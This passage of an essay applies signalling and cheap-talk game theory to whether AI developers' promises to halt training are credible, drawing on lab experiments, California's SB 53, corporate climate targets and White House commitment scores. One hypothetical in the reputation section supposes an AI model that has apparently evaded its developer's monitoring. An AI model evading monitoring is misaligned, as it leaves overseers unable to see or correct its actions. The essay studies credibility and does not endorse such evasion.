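*k* measures how much lying lowers the developer's payoff. When *k* is 0, the model is the earlier cheap talk game, in which a developer with a bias of 0.25 or more can't reveal anything. When *k* is above 0, the announcement is informative as long as the bias is below *k* + 0.25.

The table works through a bias of 0.25 and a lying cost of 0.5.

| True odds of halting | What the developer says | What outsiders conclude |
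|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 10% |
| 20% | 53% | 20% |
| 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Anything above 46% | 100% | 73% on average |

Almost every developer exaggerates its odds, but outsiders aren't fooled, because they know how much a developer with given odds will exaggerate and they correct for it. Developers still have to exaggerate, because outsiders would underestimate an honest one. If a developer with true odds of 20% said "20 percent", outsiders would apply their usual correction and conclude that its odds were below 4%.

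Each developer has to exaggerate enough that those with slightly lower odds won't find it worthwhile to copy its claim. Claims therefore rise faster than the true odds and reach 100% before the odds do. Developers near the top can't set themselves apart with a higher claim, so they all claim 100%. Kartik shows that some pooling at the top remains however costly lying is, although the pool shrinks as the cost rises.

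In this example, the announcement removes 84% of the residual variance, whereas a costless announcement would remove none. But outsiders still can't tell a developer with a 50% chance of halting from one that is certain to halt.

Developers can also avoid lying by being vague. In an extension of the model, there is no penalty for a vague statement if the truth falls within its range. Outsiders then do best to assume the lowest odds consistent with the words, because a developer with higher odds would have said something stronger. By this reasoning, they should take "would strongly consider pausing" to mean that the odds of a pause are low.

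When lying costs are very small, every developer may make the strongest formal claim available. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) shows that informal talk alongside the formal claim can still be informative. Its example is a sales agent who hands in an inflated forecast and adds, "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual." If every developer officially promised a halt, outsiders might learn more from an executive's offhand remark about how likely a halt was than from the promise.

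Even tiny lying costs also rule out babbling whenever the cheap-talk game has an informative equilibrium. In the version where all values are equally likely, only the most informative equilibrium survives. This is a better reason to expect the three groups in the earlier example than both sides' preference for them.

### Burning money

A developer could also publicly destroy some of its own money. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) adds this option to Crawford and Sobel's model. Burning a million dollars costs every developer the same amount, so it can meet Spence's condition only if some developers value the regulator's trust more than others. In the two-type halting game, both types value that trust equally, so burning money fails the condition. On the sliding scale, a developer with high odds of halting loses more from being underrated than one with low odds,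 so it will burn more to avoid it. Burned money can then reveal every developer's odds exactly.

Developers would rather be vague than burn enough money to be that precise. With a bias of 0.05, an extra unit of trust is worth 0.1 to a developer that outsiders have judged correctly. To stop others from copying it, a developer has to burn 0.1 times its true odds, or 0.08 if those odds are 80%. Averaged over all developers, the burned money and the remaining disappointment add up to a loss of about 0.053. With the three vague groups, the average loss is only 0.018.

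Kartik (2006), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, corrected an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem and showed that full revelation is still possible. But the option to burn money almost never makes talk credible if it wouldn't have been credible on its own. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication*, find that burning money can make persuasive messages credible when a mediator passes them on and decides how much to burn for each report. This works only with an intermediate degree of commitment.

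### Do people pay a price for breaking promises?

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested whether a free promise changes behavior in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). Player A could end the game, giving both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six. Without messages, 56% of A players trusted B and 44% of B players chose to roll. When B could first send A a handwritten note, the figures rose to 74% and 67%. The players were anonymous and played once, so B had no reputation to protect, and B could gain $4 by breaking a promise to roll.

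Charness and Dufwenberg attributed promise-keeping to guilt, because a promise raises the recipient's hopes and the person who made it dislikes disappointing them. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg proposed a simpler reason, that people dislike breaking their word. To separate the two, Vanberg let pairs exchange messages and then gave half of the decision-makers a new partner without telling the partners. A new partner who had received a promise from someone else would therefore expect just as much. Decision-makers chose the generous option about three-quarters of the time when they had made a promise to their own partner, but only about half the time when someone else had made a promise to their new partner. The second rate was similar to the rate when nobody had made a promise.

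This is discouraging for promises by organizations, because the people who make them often aren't the ones who must keep them. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had lost its heads of ethics and safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its AI safety teams. If Vanberg's result carries over, their successors will feel less bound by the promises those people made. A promise by a chief executive who controls the decision and expects to stay should count for more.

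Groups may also find lying easier. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig had people report a die roll that determined their pay. People lied considerably more after discussing the report in a group, even when their lie didn't benefit the other members. In these discussions, they gave more arguments for lying than for honesty. *Do Groups Lie More than Individuals?* (2009), by Taya Cohen and colleagues, found that groups lied more than individuals when lying was sure to benefit them, but less when honesty was the better strategy. Groups seem to be more calculating, which would make a company's board more like the theory's self-interested speakers than the students in most experiments are.

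### What the law adds to the price

The law can punish a developer for misstating its beliefs, which is a lying cost, or for failing to do what it said, which ties its hands. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, does some of each. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether they are following it. It also bars false statements about their models' catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. So a developer that says "we would probably halt" and later changes its mind has not necessarily broken this rule.

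SB 53 also ties a developer's hands by penalizing it for not following its own framework. This makes a promise to halt riskier in the framework than in an interview. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the trigger has a 50% chance of occurring, an earnest developer would expect to pay at most $150,000 for one broken promise, and an opportunist at most $450,000. The penalty would separate the two types only if being believed were worth between $150,000 and $450,000, which is very little for a company of this size. A developer can also amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

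The law is easier to enforce against precise commitments than vague ones. A prosecutor could prove that a developer broke a promise to stop training within a week of a named test result much more easily than that it didn't "strongly consider" pausing. This gives developers a legal reason to prefer vague wording, so a developer that makes a precise commitment anyway reveals more than it would have without the law.

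Securities law mostly works as a lying cost. A US statute of 1995 protects listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts and plans that turn out wrong, if the company included meaningful warnings or didn't know the statement was false. The statute doesn't protect statements made in connection with a company's first public share offering, so what OpenAI or Anthropic says in its offering documents about halting is legally riskier than the same words a few years later.

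Even then, a company's statement about its plans isn't automatically false because the plan fails. Courts take specific warnings into account, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't untrue merely because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A developer would face the most legal risk if it told investors that it would probably halt while its internal documents showed that it had no such plan. Warning investors that a halt is possible carries comparatively little risk. An opportunist's lawyers would probably recommend the same warning, so outsiders should learn little from finding one in a prospectus.

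## Reputation built on past announcements

A company that breaks a promise may be fined, and outsiders may also stop believing it. A developer that needs the trust of regulators and customers year after year could lose far more from losing that trust than from SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, so even an opportunistic developer may keep its word.

### When an opportunist keeps its word

Suppose outsiders' trust is worth *v* a year to a developer, and breaking a promise today would gain it *g* but end that trust for good. The discount factor, δ, is how much the developer values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. An opportunist keeps its promise as long as

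*g < δv + δ²v + δ³v + …, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ).*

If trust is worth 10 a year and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 90. The opportunist would go through with a halt if it lost 60 by doing so, but not if it lost 120.

That limit depends on how long the developer expects to need trust. If it expects the race to end in two years and trust to stop mattering then, the future is worth only 9 + 8.1, or about 17, so the developer would carry on in both cases.

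The limit also depends on how likely outsiders are to notice a breach. If they would notice only half the time, the expected loss is half as large and the limit falls from 90 to 45. To notice a broken promise to halt, outsiders would have to know that the trigger had occurred, and the developer may be the only one that does.

### Small promises before a large one

A halt would probably hurt a developer far more than keeping any of its earlier promises did. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies this kind of problem, in which a listener has to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In the model, a speaker becomes credible by being reliable, and may at some point do best to exploit that credibility.

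In a simple example, an adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who gains whatever the listener loses. The listener is 80% sure the adviser is a friend. The adviser will give advice four times, with 1 at stake each of the first three times and 20 the last time. An enemy who lies the first time gains 1, but the listener never believes the adviser again. An enemy who tells the truth three times loses 3 but then gains 20 by lying the fourth time, so the enemy does better by waiting until the stakes are high to lie.

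The listener can anticipate this but can't do much about it. A friend and an enemy would both have told the truth the first three times, so when the fourth piece of advice arrives, the listener is still only 80% sure the adviser is a friend. Following the advice is the best choice, with an expected gain of 12 (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20), but it carries a one in five chance of losing 20.

A developer's record of keeping small promises is also weak evidence that it is earnest. Suppose it has promised ten times to publish a safety report on schedule and has kept every promise. An earnest developer would always keep such promises. An opportunist would keep each one with a probability of 95%, because they are easy to keep and a missed report looks bad. The chance that an opportunist would keep all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the likelihood ratio of an earnest developer to an opportunist is 1/0.60,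 or 1.67.

A regulator that started at even odds would now be 63% sure that the developer was earnest. If an earnest developer would halt 70% of the time and an opportunist 10%, as before, the chance of a halt rises from 40% to about 48%, still short of the 50% the regulator needs. One kept promise that an opportunist would have broken half the time has a likelihood ratio of 2, which makes it stronger evidence than all ten reports together. A promise to stop a training run for a week over a minor finding might be of that kind.

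Sobel's theory also explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. They work as long as future cooperation is worth more to each party than what it could gain by breaking the arrangement now.

### Good conduct from a small chance of honesty

Reputation seems unable to work if everyone knows when a relationship will end. Reinhard Selten showed this with a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one in each town. Fighting a competitor is expensive and only worthwhile if it scares off later ones. The store won't fight in the last town, because no competitors remain to scare off. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the second-to-last town would scare nobody, and the store won't fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the store never fights.

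When a chain store faces a known, finite number of potential competitors, backward induction predicts that it will never fight one that enters its market. People don't behave like that, and *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) explains why by adding a little uncertainty about the store's payoffs. If there is a small chance that the store likes to fight, an ordinary store can gain by imitating one that does. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a similar explanation the same year.

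The same idea applies to promises. Suppose 100 outsiders decide one after another whether to rely on a developer's promise, each knowing how the developer treated the earlier ones. An outsider who relies on the promise gets 1 if the developer keeps its word and −1 if it doesn't. An outsider who doesn't rely on it gets 0. An opportunistic developer gets 1 for keeping its word, 2 for breaking it, and 0 if the outsider doesn't rely on it. If outsiders are certain that the developer is an opportunist, Selten's argument applies and none of them relies on its promise.

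Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer is earnest and always keeps promises of this size. The last outsider will rely on the developer's promise only if at least 50% sure that the developer is earnest, because an opportunist would certainly break the last promise. The second-to-last outsider needs to be only 25% sure, because an opportunist will sometimes keep that promise in the hope of exploiting the last outsider. The threshold halves for each earlier outsider and is well below 1% for the eighth from the end, so an opportunist keeps the first 93 promises and starts to break some only in the last seven.

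After those 93 kept promises, outsiders are still only 1% sure that the developer is earnest, since an opportunist would have kept them too. Outsiders were right to rely on each promise, but only because the developer still had something to lose. A long record can therefore show that a company's incentives have been good without showing how the company will behave when those incentives change.

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, apply this approach to announcements. Their honest type does whatever it announced, while an opportunist may do something else. In the journal version, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) explain that when outsiders think a breach is likely and the speaker keeps its word, they become more confident that it is honest. If outsiders thought the chance of a breach was 50% or more, a kept promise at least doubles their estimate of the probability that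 the speaker is honest. Starting from 1%, this can happen at most six times before the estimate passes 50%, so if a speaker always keeps its word, outsiders soon mostly expect it to.

A patient speaker can therefore often do about as well as if it could bind itself in advance. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call the general result the Stackelberg payoff theorem. Fudenberg and colleagues find that it doesn't always hold for announcements. A patient speaker can secure a high payoff if listeners are unsure which actions it can take at the time, but it may get a low one if they know.

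They also describe how a speaker that makes an announcement before it knows what will be feasible may lose reputation on average, even if it keeps its word whenever it can. A developer that promises a halt years ahead faces this problem, because a government contract might require it to keep a model running when the time comes.

Reputation is also an imperfect substitute for commitment when the best strategy to commit to involves some deception. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, find that a speaker relying on its future credibility can do as well as one with full commitment only if the best strategy to commit to is honest. The think tank described earlier would do best by committing to recommend its favorite reform even in some cases where the reform was bad. Because that strategy is dishonest, the think tank would probably do worse relying on its reputation alone.

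### Honest speakers who protect their name

In the models discussed so far, a concern for reputation only improves behavior, but *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) shows that it can also make an honest adviser lie. The adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects a bias, so the adviser may lie to avoid looking biased.

For example, an AI model seems to have evaded its developer's monitoring, and the developer investigates. The alarm is equally likely to be real or false. The regulator, which decides whether training must stop, thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer shares its aims and a 50% chance that the developer would say "false alarm" whatever it found.

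If a developer that shares the regulator's aims reports honestly, saying "false alarm" lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance that they share aims from 50% to 33%, and saying "real" raises it to 100%. When the alarm is false, an honest report leads to the right decision, which is worth 1 to the developer. Saying "real" instead causes a pointless halt but leaves the developer's reputation 67 percentage points higher than honesty would. The developer does better to lie if moving from complete distrust to complete trust is worth more than 1.5 to it.

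Once the regulator expects this, "real" is no longer evidence of a problem. Morris finds that if the adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information.

An earnest developer faces similar pressure when asked how likely it is to halt. If its honest answer is 40%, but people expect an opportunist trying to sound candid to say the same, it may say 70% instead. An inflated number is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. By the same reasoning, a developer with a strong reputation can more easily give a low number, because one unwelcome answer will harm it less.

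### When the people change

These models treat the speaker as a single person with one memory, but an organization's leaders and staff come and go. If new leaders have a 20% chance of taking over each year, the chance that the original ones are still in charge after three years is 51%. Suppose ten kept promises have made a regulator 63% sure that the original leaders are earnest, and it would give any successors a 50% chance of being earnest. Its estimate for whoever is in charge three years later should be about 56%, which means it has lost about half of what it learned from the record.

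Outsiders often can't follow individuals, so they judge them by the organization they belong to. Jean Tirole modeled this in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). In the model, outsiders see each member's record imperfectly and fill the gaps with what they know about the group.

If outsiders notice half of all breaches, a member with no known breach is 95% likely to be reliable in a group where 90% of members keep their word, but only 33% likely in a group where 20% do. An outsider who needs to be 50% sure will rely on the first member but not the second.

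People who join a trusted group have a reason to be honest, because they have trust to lose. If the group is distrusted, good behavior won't earn newcomers trust, at least for a long time, so they might as well act in their short-term interest. A bad reputation can therefore outlast everyone who caused it. Tirole's model suggests that replacing a distrusted developer's chief executive would do little by itself to restore trust, unless outsiders could see the new executive's record clearly enough to judge it separately from the developer's.

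Members also have less reason to protect a good collective reputation, because everyone shares the benefit while one person or team may keep the gain from a breach. Outsiders who hear a company's promise want to know who will decide whether to keep it, and what that person would lose by breaking it.

### Words against deeds in the laboratory

Outsiders usually have both a company's current promise and some record of its past behavior. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared the two as predictors. Groups of 20 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, played three games for ten rounds each and met a new partner every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair first sent a message about what they would do. In others, one player saw what their partner had done in the previous round with somebody else.

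The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In the stag hunt, unlike in Aumann's game, a player who didn't cooperate got 55 whatever their partner did, so they had nothing to gain by falsely promising to cooperate.

| Game | Messages that matched the action | Previous actions that matched the action |
|---|---|---|
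| Stag hunt | 89% | 80% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 63% | 72% |
| Chicken | 54% | 67% |

In the stag hunt, where nobody had a reason to lie, players' announcements predicted what they would do better than their past actions did. Past actions were the better predictor in the other two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 86% of the players who cooperated had said they would, but so had 52% of those who didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The ratio for having cooperated in the previous round was about 2.7.

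In a second experiment, reported in *Words, Deeds, and Lies* (2006), Duffy and Feltovich showed players both their partner's current message and their partner's action in the previous round. In half of the sessions, players also saw their partner's message from the previous round, so they could tell whether the partner had lied. Senders were somewhat more truthful in those sessions. The table covers senders in the prisoner's dilemma who said they would cooperate.

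| What the sender had done in the previous round | Sender then cooperated | Receiver cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to cooperate and did | 85% | 43% |
| Said they wouldn't cooperate and didn't | 26% | 43% |
| Promised to cooperate and didn't | 8% | 17% |

The same promise was worth ten times as much from a sender who had just kept one as from one who had just broken one. Receivers were right to be wary of liars. But they cooperated as often with senders who had honestly announced that they wouldn't cooperate as with senders who had cooperated, even though the honest non-cooperators kept their new promise only a quarter of the time. Similarly, a developer that openly said it would race, and then raced, would have shown that it was candid but not that it could stop.

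Some senders also exploited the reputation they had built. Among senders who had just kept a promise to cooperate and were making another, the share who kept the new promise fell from about 85% to 70% in the last round. Duffy and Feltovich point out that if all of these senders had been exploiting their reputation, none would have cooperated in that round, so most weren't building a reputation just to exploit it.

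However, the stakes were the same in every round, and no payoff was above $1. The experiment supports using a kept promise to predict whether the next promise of similar size will be kept. It didn't test whether somebody who keeps ten small promises will keep a large one.

Announcements may matter most when the announcer has no track record. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, ran a version of Selten's game in which each defender faced eight possible entrants in turn. One defender in three was strong and preferred to fight, while the rest preferred to give in. Entrants saw how the defender had responded to earlier challenges. In the second part of the experiment, defenders could also send each entrant a private message saying whether they would fight. Later entrants never saw these messages, so a bluff couldn't damage the defender's reputation for keeping its word.

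When there were no messages, 83% of the first entrants challenged the defender, but only 38% did so after a threat. In theory the threats should have had no effect, since both types of defender would send them. Weak defenders also fought more often in the first period if they had threatened to. The effect on entrants had largely disappeared by the third period, when they could judge the defender by its past actions.

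Threats made less difference once a defender had backed down, but 85% of entrants challenged after a threat, compared with 95% when there were no messages. Entrants had some reason to hesitate, because defenders who had backed down before fought 17% of the time when messages were possible and less than 3% of the time when they weren't.

Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat showed the sender understood the game, or that people like to act consistently with what they have said. The order of play may also explain part of the result, because everyone played five repetitions without messages first. In theory the first entrants should have stayed out even without a threat, and some may have learned this by the time messages were allowed.

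Outsiders have no long record of how developers respond when a dangerous trigger occurs. In that sense, a halt is like the first period of this game, and people may give a developer's words more weight now than after they have seen the developer tested once.

### Who notices a missed climate target

In the laboratory, the computer shows every breach to the next player. Companies' climate targets allow a more realistic test because they are public promises about future conduct with a deadline. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used the companies' reports to CDP, the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures, and looked for press coverage of the results.

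| Outcome | Companies | Share | Covered by the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% | 3 |
| Silently dropped it | 320 | 31% | 0 |

Companies in the last row stopped reporting on the target without disclosing whether they had met it. Finnair, for example, didn't mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

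Some companies that dropped a target replaced it with a more ambitious one, so dropping a target isn't always an evasion. On average, companies that dropped targets had cut their emissions about as much as those that met them. But they had more often been behind schedule, and Jiang and colleagues calculate that 63% of the companies that dropped a target for total emissions would have missed it.

These missing results make the record look better than it is. Among companies that reported an outcome, 88% met their target. If 63% of the dropped targets would have been missed, the true success rate would be about 72%. An outsider who judges companies by the promises they still talk about will trust them too much. Developers can also replace a promise before it is tested, as Anthropic did with its earlier commitment to pause.

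Companies that missed their targets faced little penalty. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, trading volume, shareholder proposals or the tone of press coverage. Environmental ratings didn't fall significantly either, except that one agency lowered its ratings of companies that had missed an unambitious target. With only 88 companies in this group, the tests could have failed to detect a small penalty, but they would probably have detected a large one.

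Announcing the targets improved companies' press coverage and environmental ratings, but the press and the rating agencies mostly didn't check later whether companies met them. Share prices didn't react to the announcements, so investors may have treated them as cheap talk from the start.

Under the keep-or-break condition, if outsiders notice 3 breaches in 88, a future worth 90 deters an opportunist only from breaches that would gain it less than about 3. Even a company that valued its reputation highly would therefore break almost any promise that was costly to keep.

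The three companies whose missed targets the press reported, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2% relative to the returns predicted from market movements. Two cases are weak evidence, but if the falls were a penalty, they penalized companies that had been honest about missing their targets. Of the reports that Jiang and colleagues found from companies with missed targets, only a third acknowledged the miss.

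Companies whose emissions got more press coverage met their targets more often and dropped them less often, which suggests that scrutiny helps, although those companies may differ in other ways too. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies which set targets later tended to have worse environmental performance, perhaps because they had seen that nobody was checking. By 2025, 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target (Jones 2026, *Emission Impossible*), so announcing one can't do much to distinguish earnest companies from the rest.

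Leading AI developers get far more attention than a typical company with an emissions target, so outsiders would probably notice more of their breaches. But a 2020 emissions target comes due on a date everybody knows, whereas a promise to halt comes due only when a trigger occurs, and outsiders may never learn that it has.

### Scoring AI companies' promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. They gave a company a point for each item on which it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it was keeping its promise.

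The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke half of their promises. Most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. But a company earns no trust for a kept promise that outsiders can't tell from a broken one.

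High scores are hard to interpret too. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. Fourteen got full marks for labeling AI-made images and audio, many of them because they didn't make any. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. When a company keeps a promise to do what it already does, that is little evidence of how it would handle a harder one.

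The more demanding items give better evidence. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share nonpublic safety information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority. But none of the 30 items required a company to stop training a model or give up a product. OpenAI's 83% reflects relatively small promises, like the ten safety reports, so it should change an outsider's estimate of the chance of a halt only slightly.

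Vague wording made even these promises difficult to check. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, which the whole team then settled. One commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean almost anything. If two researchers using the same documents and criteria disagree about a quarter of the time, customers and regulators are unlikely to agree that a company has broken its word, and the company has little reason to fear that they will.

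## One announcement heard by investors, regulators and rivals

Others besides the regulator hear a developer's promise to halt. Investors may sell if they expect six idle months, a rival may speed up, and employees may decide to stay or leave. These reactions matter even if nobody could prove that the developer had broken its word, because they begin as soon as people believe the promise.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can make a public statement believable when neither audience would have believed it in private. A second audience can also lead the first to doubt a statement it would have believed in private.

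### Adding up the reasons to lie

In the model, the speaker knows which of two situations is true. Each audience chooses between two responses and wants the one that fits the true situation. The speaker gets 0 from an audience that responds wrongly and the following amounts from one that responds correctly. An amount is negative if the speaker would rather that audience respond wrongly.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
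|---|---|---|
| First audience responds correctly | v₁ | v₂ |
| Second audience responds correctly | w₁ | w₂ |

The speaker can be honest with the first audience in private if v₁ and v₂ are both positive, and with the second if w₁ and w₂ are. In public it can't tell them different things, so only the sums matter. An honest equilibrium exists if

*v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.*

Suppose a firm knows whether its finances are strong or weak. It always wants bond raters to think they are strong and its union to think they are weak, so neither would believe what it said in private. But if a weak firm publicly claims to be strong, it may lose more from higher wage demands than it gains from a better bond rating. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In one-sided discipline, the speaker would be honest with one audience even in private, and that audience's presence keeps it honest with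 the other. In subversion, the speaker is so tempted to lie to one audience that the other can't believe it either.

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the model on 48 Princeton students, who played first in pairs and then in groups of three. The first three columns of numbers show what the sender gained from a correct response in each of the two situations, and the last three show how often senders told the truth.

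| Case | First audience | Second audience | Both | Truthful to first alone | Truthful to second alone | Truthful in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | −10, 20 | 20, −10 | 10, 10 | 43% | 63% | 94% |
| One-sided discipline | 25, 25 | −15, −15 | 10, 10 | 96% | 72% | 92% |
| Subversion | 10, 10 | −15, −15 | −5, −5 | 97% | 72% | 80% |

A sender whose messages were unrelated to the truth would be right half the time. Senders changed their behavior in the direction the theory predicts, although in the subversion game they remained more honest than it predicts.

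Listeners did worse. In the one-sided discipline game, the second listener's action matched the message only 17% of the time, even though 92% of messages were true. Listeners who ignored the messages would have matched them about half the time, so these listeners were mostly acting against them. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that they noticed their own conflict with the sender but overlooked the first listener's effect on the sender. They made such mistakes less often with practice. A regulator could make the same mistake by dismissing a developer's promise as self-serving without considering how it could hurt the developer with other audiences.

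In the two-situation model, a speaker that would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this does not always hold when the speaker has three possible types.

Farrell and Gibbons also assume that neither audience cares what the other does, whereas investors do care whether a regulator imposes a rule. Li and Peeters (2016), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, ran an experiment in which a company had a reason to understate the size of a market to two potential entrants. Its messages contained more truth than theory predicts, and the entrants noticed. But their entry decisions were no more efficient than without messages.

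### Who has to hear a promise to halt

Suppose the regulator's trust is worth 10 to a developer of either type. If investors expect a halt, they charge more for capital, which costs an earnest developer 6 and an opportunist 15, because the opportunist plans to keep training and needs more money. Both types would promise to halt if only the regulator were listening, and neither would if only investors were.

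When both audiences are listening, an earnest developer gains 4 from making the promise and an opportunist loses 5, so only the earnest developer makes it and the types separate. This is Spence's condition again, except that the cost comes from the investors' reaction.

The example now also includes a rival that speeds up when it expects a halt, which lowers either type's payoff by 5. It also includes employees who are more likely to stay at a company they consider cautious, which raises either type's payoff by 6.

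| Who hears the promise | Earnest developer's gain | Opportunist's gain | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 10 | 10 | Both |
| Investors | −6 | −15 | Neither |
| Regulator and investors | 4 | −5 | Only the earnest |
| Regulator, investors and rival | −1 | −10 | Neither |
| Regulator, investors and employees | 10 | 1 | Both |
| All four | 5 | −4 | Only the earnest |

The reactions of the rival and the employees affect both types equally, so they can't separate an earnest developer from an opportunist. But they can make the promise not worth making for an earnest developer, or worth making for an opportunist. A promise can therefore lose its credibility because too many people like it. If the employees would leave instead, perhaps because they want to build the most capable models, and the only other listeners were the regulator and investors, the promise would again not be worth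 making for either type.

Employees can also help separate the types, because they see more than outsiders do. An opportunist would gain nothing from its staff by promising to halt if they would soon realize it had no plans to do so and leave anyway. The promise would then be worth 10 to an earnest developer and −5 to an opportunist, so only the earnest developer would make it.

The weakest assumption here is that both types value the regulator's trust equally. A binding rule would force an opportunist to stop, while an earnest developer would probably have stopped anyway. If avoiding the rule were worth 20 to the opportunist, it would gain 5 by making the promise to both the regulator and investors, and the types would pool.

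Investors may not dislike a halt, either. Anthropic's shares rose after its November announcement. If investors were rewarding the delay, having them in the audience gives an opportunist another reason to announce one.

A developer might also try to avoid the cost by privately telling investors not to worry. Both types of developer would want investors to believe this, so investors should ignore the reassurance unless something supports it, such as a new contract for computing power.

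### When saying nothing pleases everyone

A speaker may prefer to stay silent even when people would believe what it said. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If the boss tells them, the one who won't get it leaves, but if the boss says nothing, both stay as long as each thinks the chance of promotion is good enough.

A developer can be in the same position. Suppose the regulator is 75% sure that the developer is earnest, which is enough for the regulator to rely on it, as in the inspection example. Investors will charge more only if they are at least 80% sure that it is earnest. A silent developer of either type then has the regulator's trust without paying investors more, which is worth 10. Neither type has any reason to speak clearly, because promising a halt would leave an earnest developer with 4, and admitting that it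 wouldn't halt would leave an opportunist with 0.

The phrase "would strongly consider pausing" may appeal to a developer for the same reason, since it lets the regulator and the investors each keep their existing beliefs. The developer avoids a precise statement because people would believe it, whereas in Stein's model nobody would.

If the regulator instead started at 50%, it would impose the rule on a silent developer, so an earnest developer would gain 4 by speaking up. A skeptical regulator may therefore get clearer statements than a trusting one.

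### Raising money in front of a competitor

A company about to sell shares wants investors to think its prospects are good, but it may want competitors to think its prospects are poor. Smith works through a 1994 model of this problem by Frank Gigler. In the model, a firm knows how strong demand is and has to raise a fixed sum by selling shares. It then competes with a rival that produces more if it expects high demand. If the firm spoke to each audience privately, it would always tell investors that demand was high and its rival that demand was low, so neither would believe it.

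The table applies Gigler's equations to a simplified version of the model in which demand is either 6 or 9 and the firm needs to raise 2. The demand level is the highest price anyone would pay for the product, and production costs nothing. Each cell shows the firm's total profit and how much of it the original owners keep.

| | Publicly claims high demand | Publicly claims low demand |
|---|---|---|
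| Demand is high | 9, of which they keep 7 | 12.25, of which they keep 6.1 |
| Demand is low | 2.25, of which they keep 1.75 | 4, of which they keep 2 |

A firm with high demand could increase its profit by pretending that demand was low, because its rival would produce less. But investors would then insist on half of the firm, instead of two-ninths, in return for their money, so its owners do better by telling the truth. The owners of a firm with low demand do too.

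This works only if neither audience matters too much. The firm would understate high demand to hold back its rival if it needed to raise only 1, and would overstate low demand to get better terms from investors if it needed 3. Smith shows that when demand can take any value in a range, the firm can at best reveal roughly where demand lies, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

But the firm may not want to reveal even this much. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a firm whose financing contract both investors and a competitor can see. They found that the reasonable equilibria are those that give the firm the highest average profit before financing costs, and that in them all types of firm often choose the same contract.

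The example above shows why the firm would prefer to say nothing, even though investors make it possible for it to be honest in public. If the two levels of demand are equally likely, the firm's average profit is 6.5 when it reveals demand and 6.8 when it doesn't, because the rival then can't match its output to demand. The owners would also keep more at either level if the firm said nothing, 7.5 instead of 7 if demand was high and 2.2 instead of 2 if it was low.

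### Why companies announce buybacks they may never make

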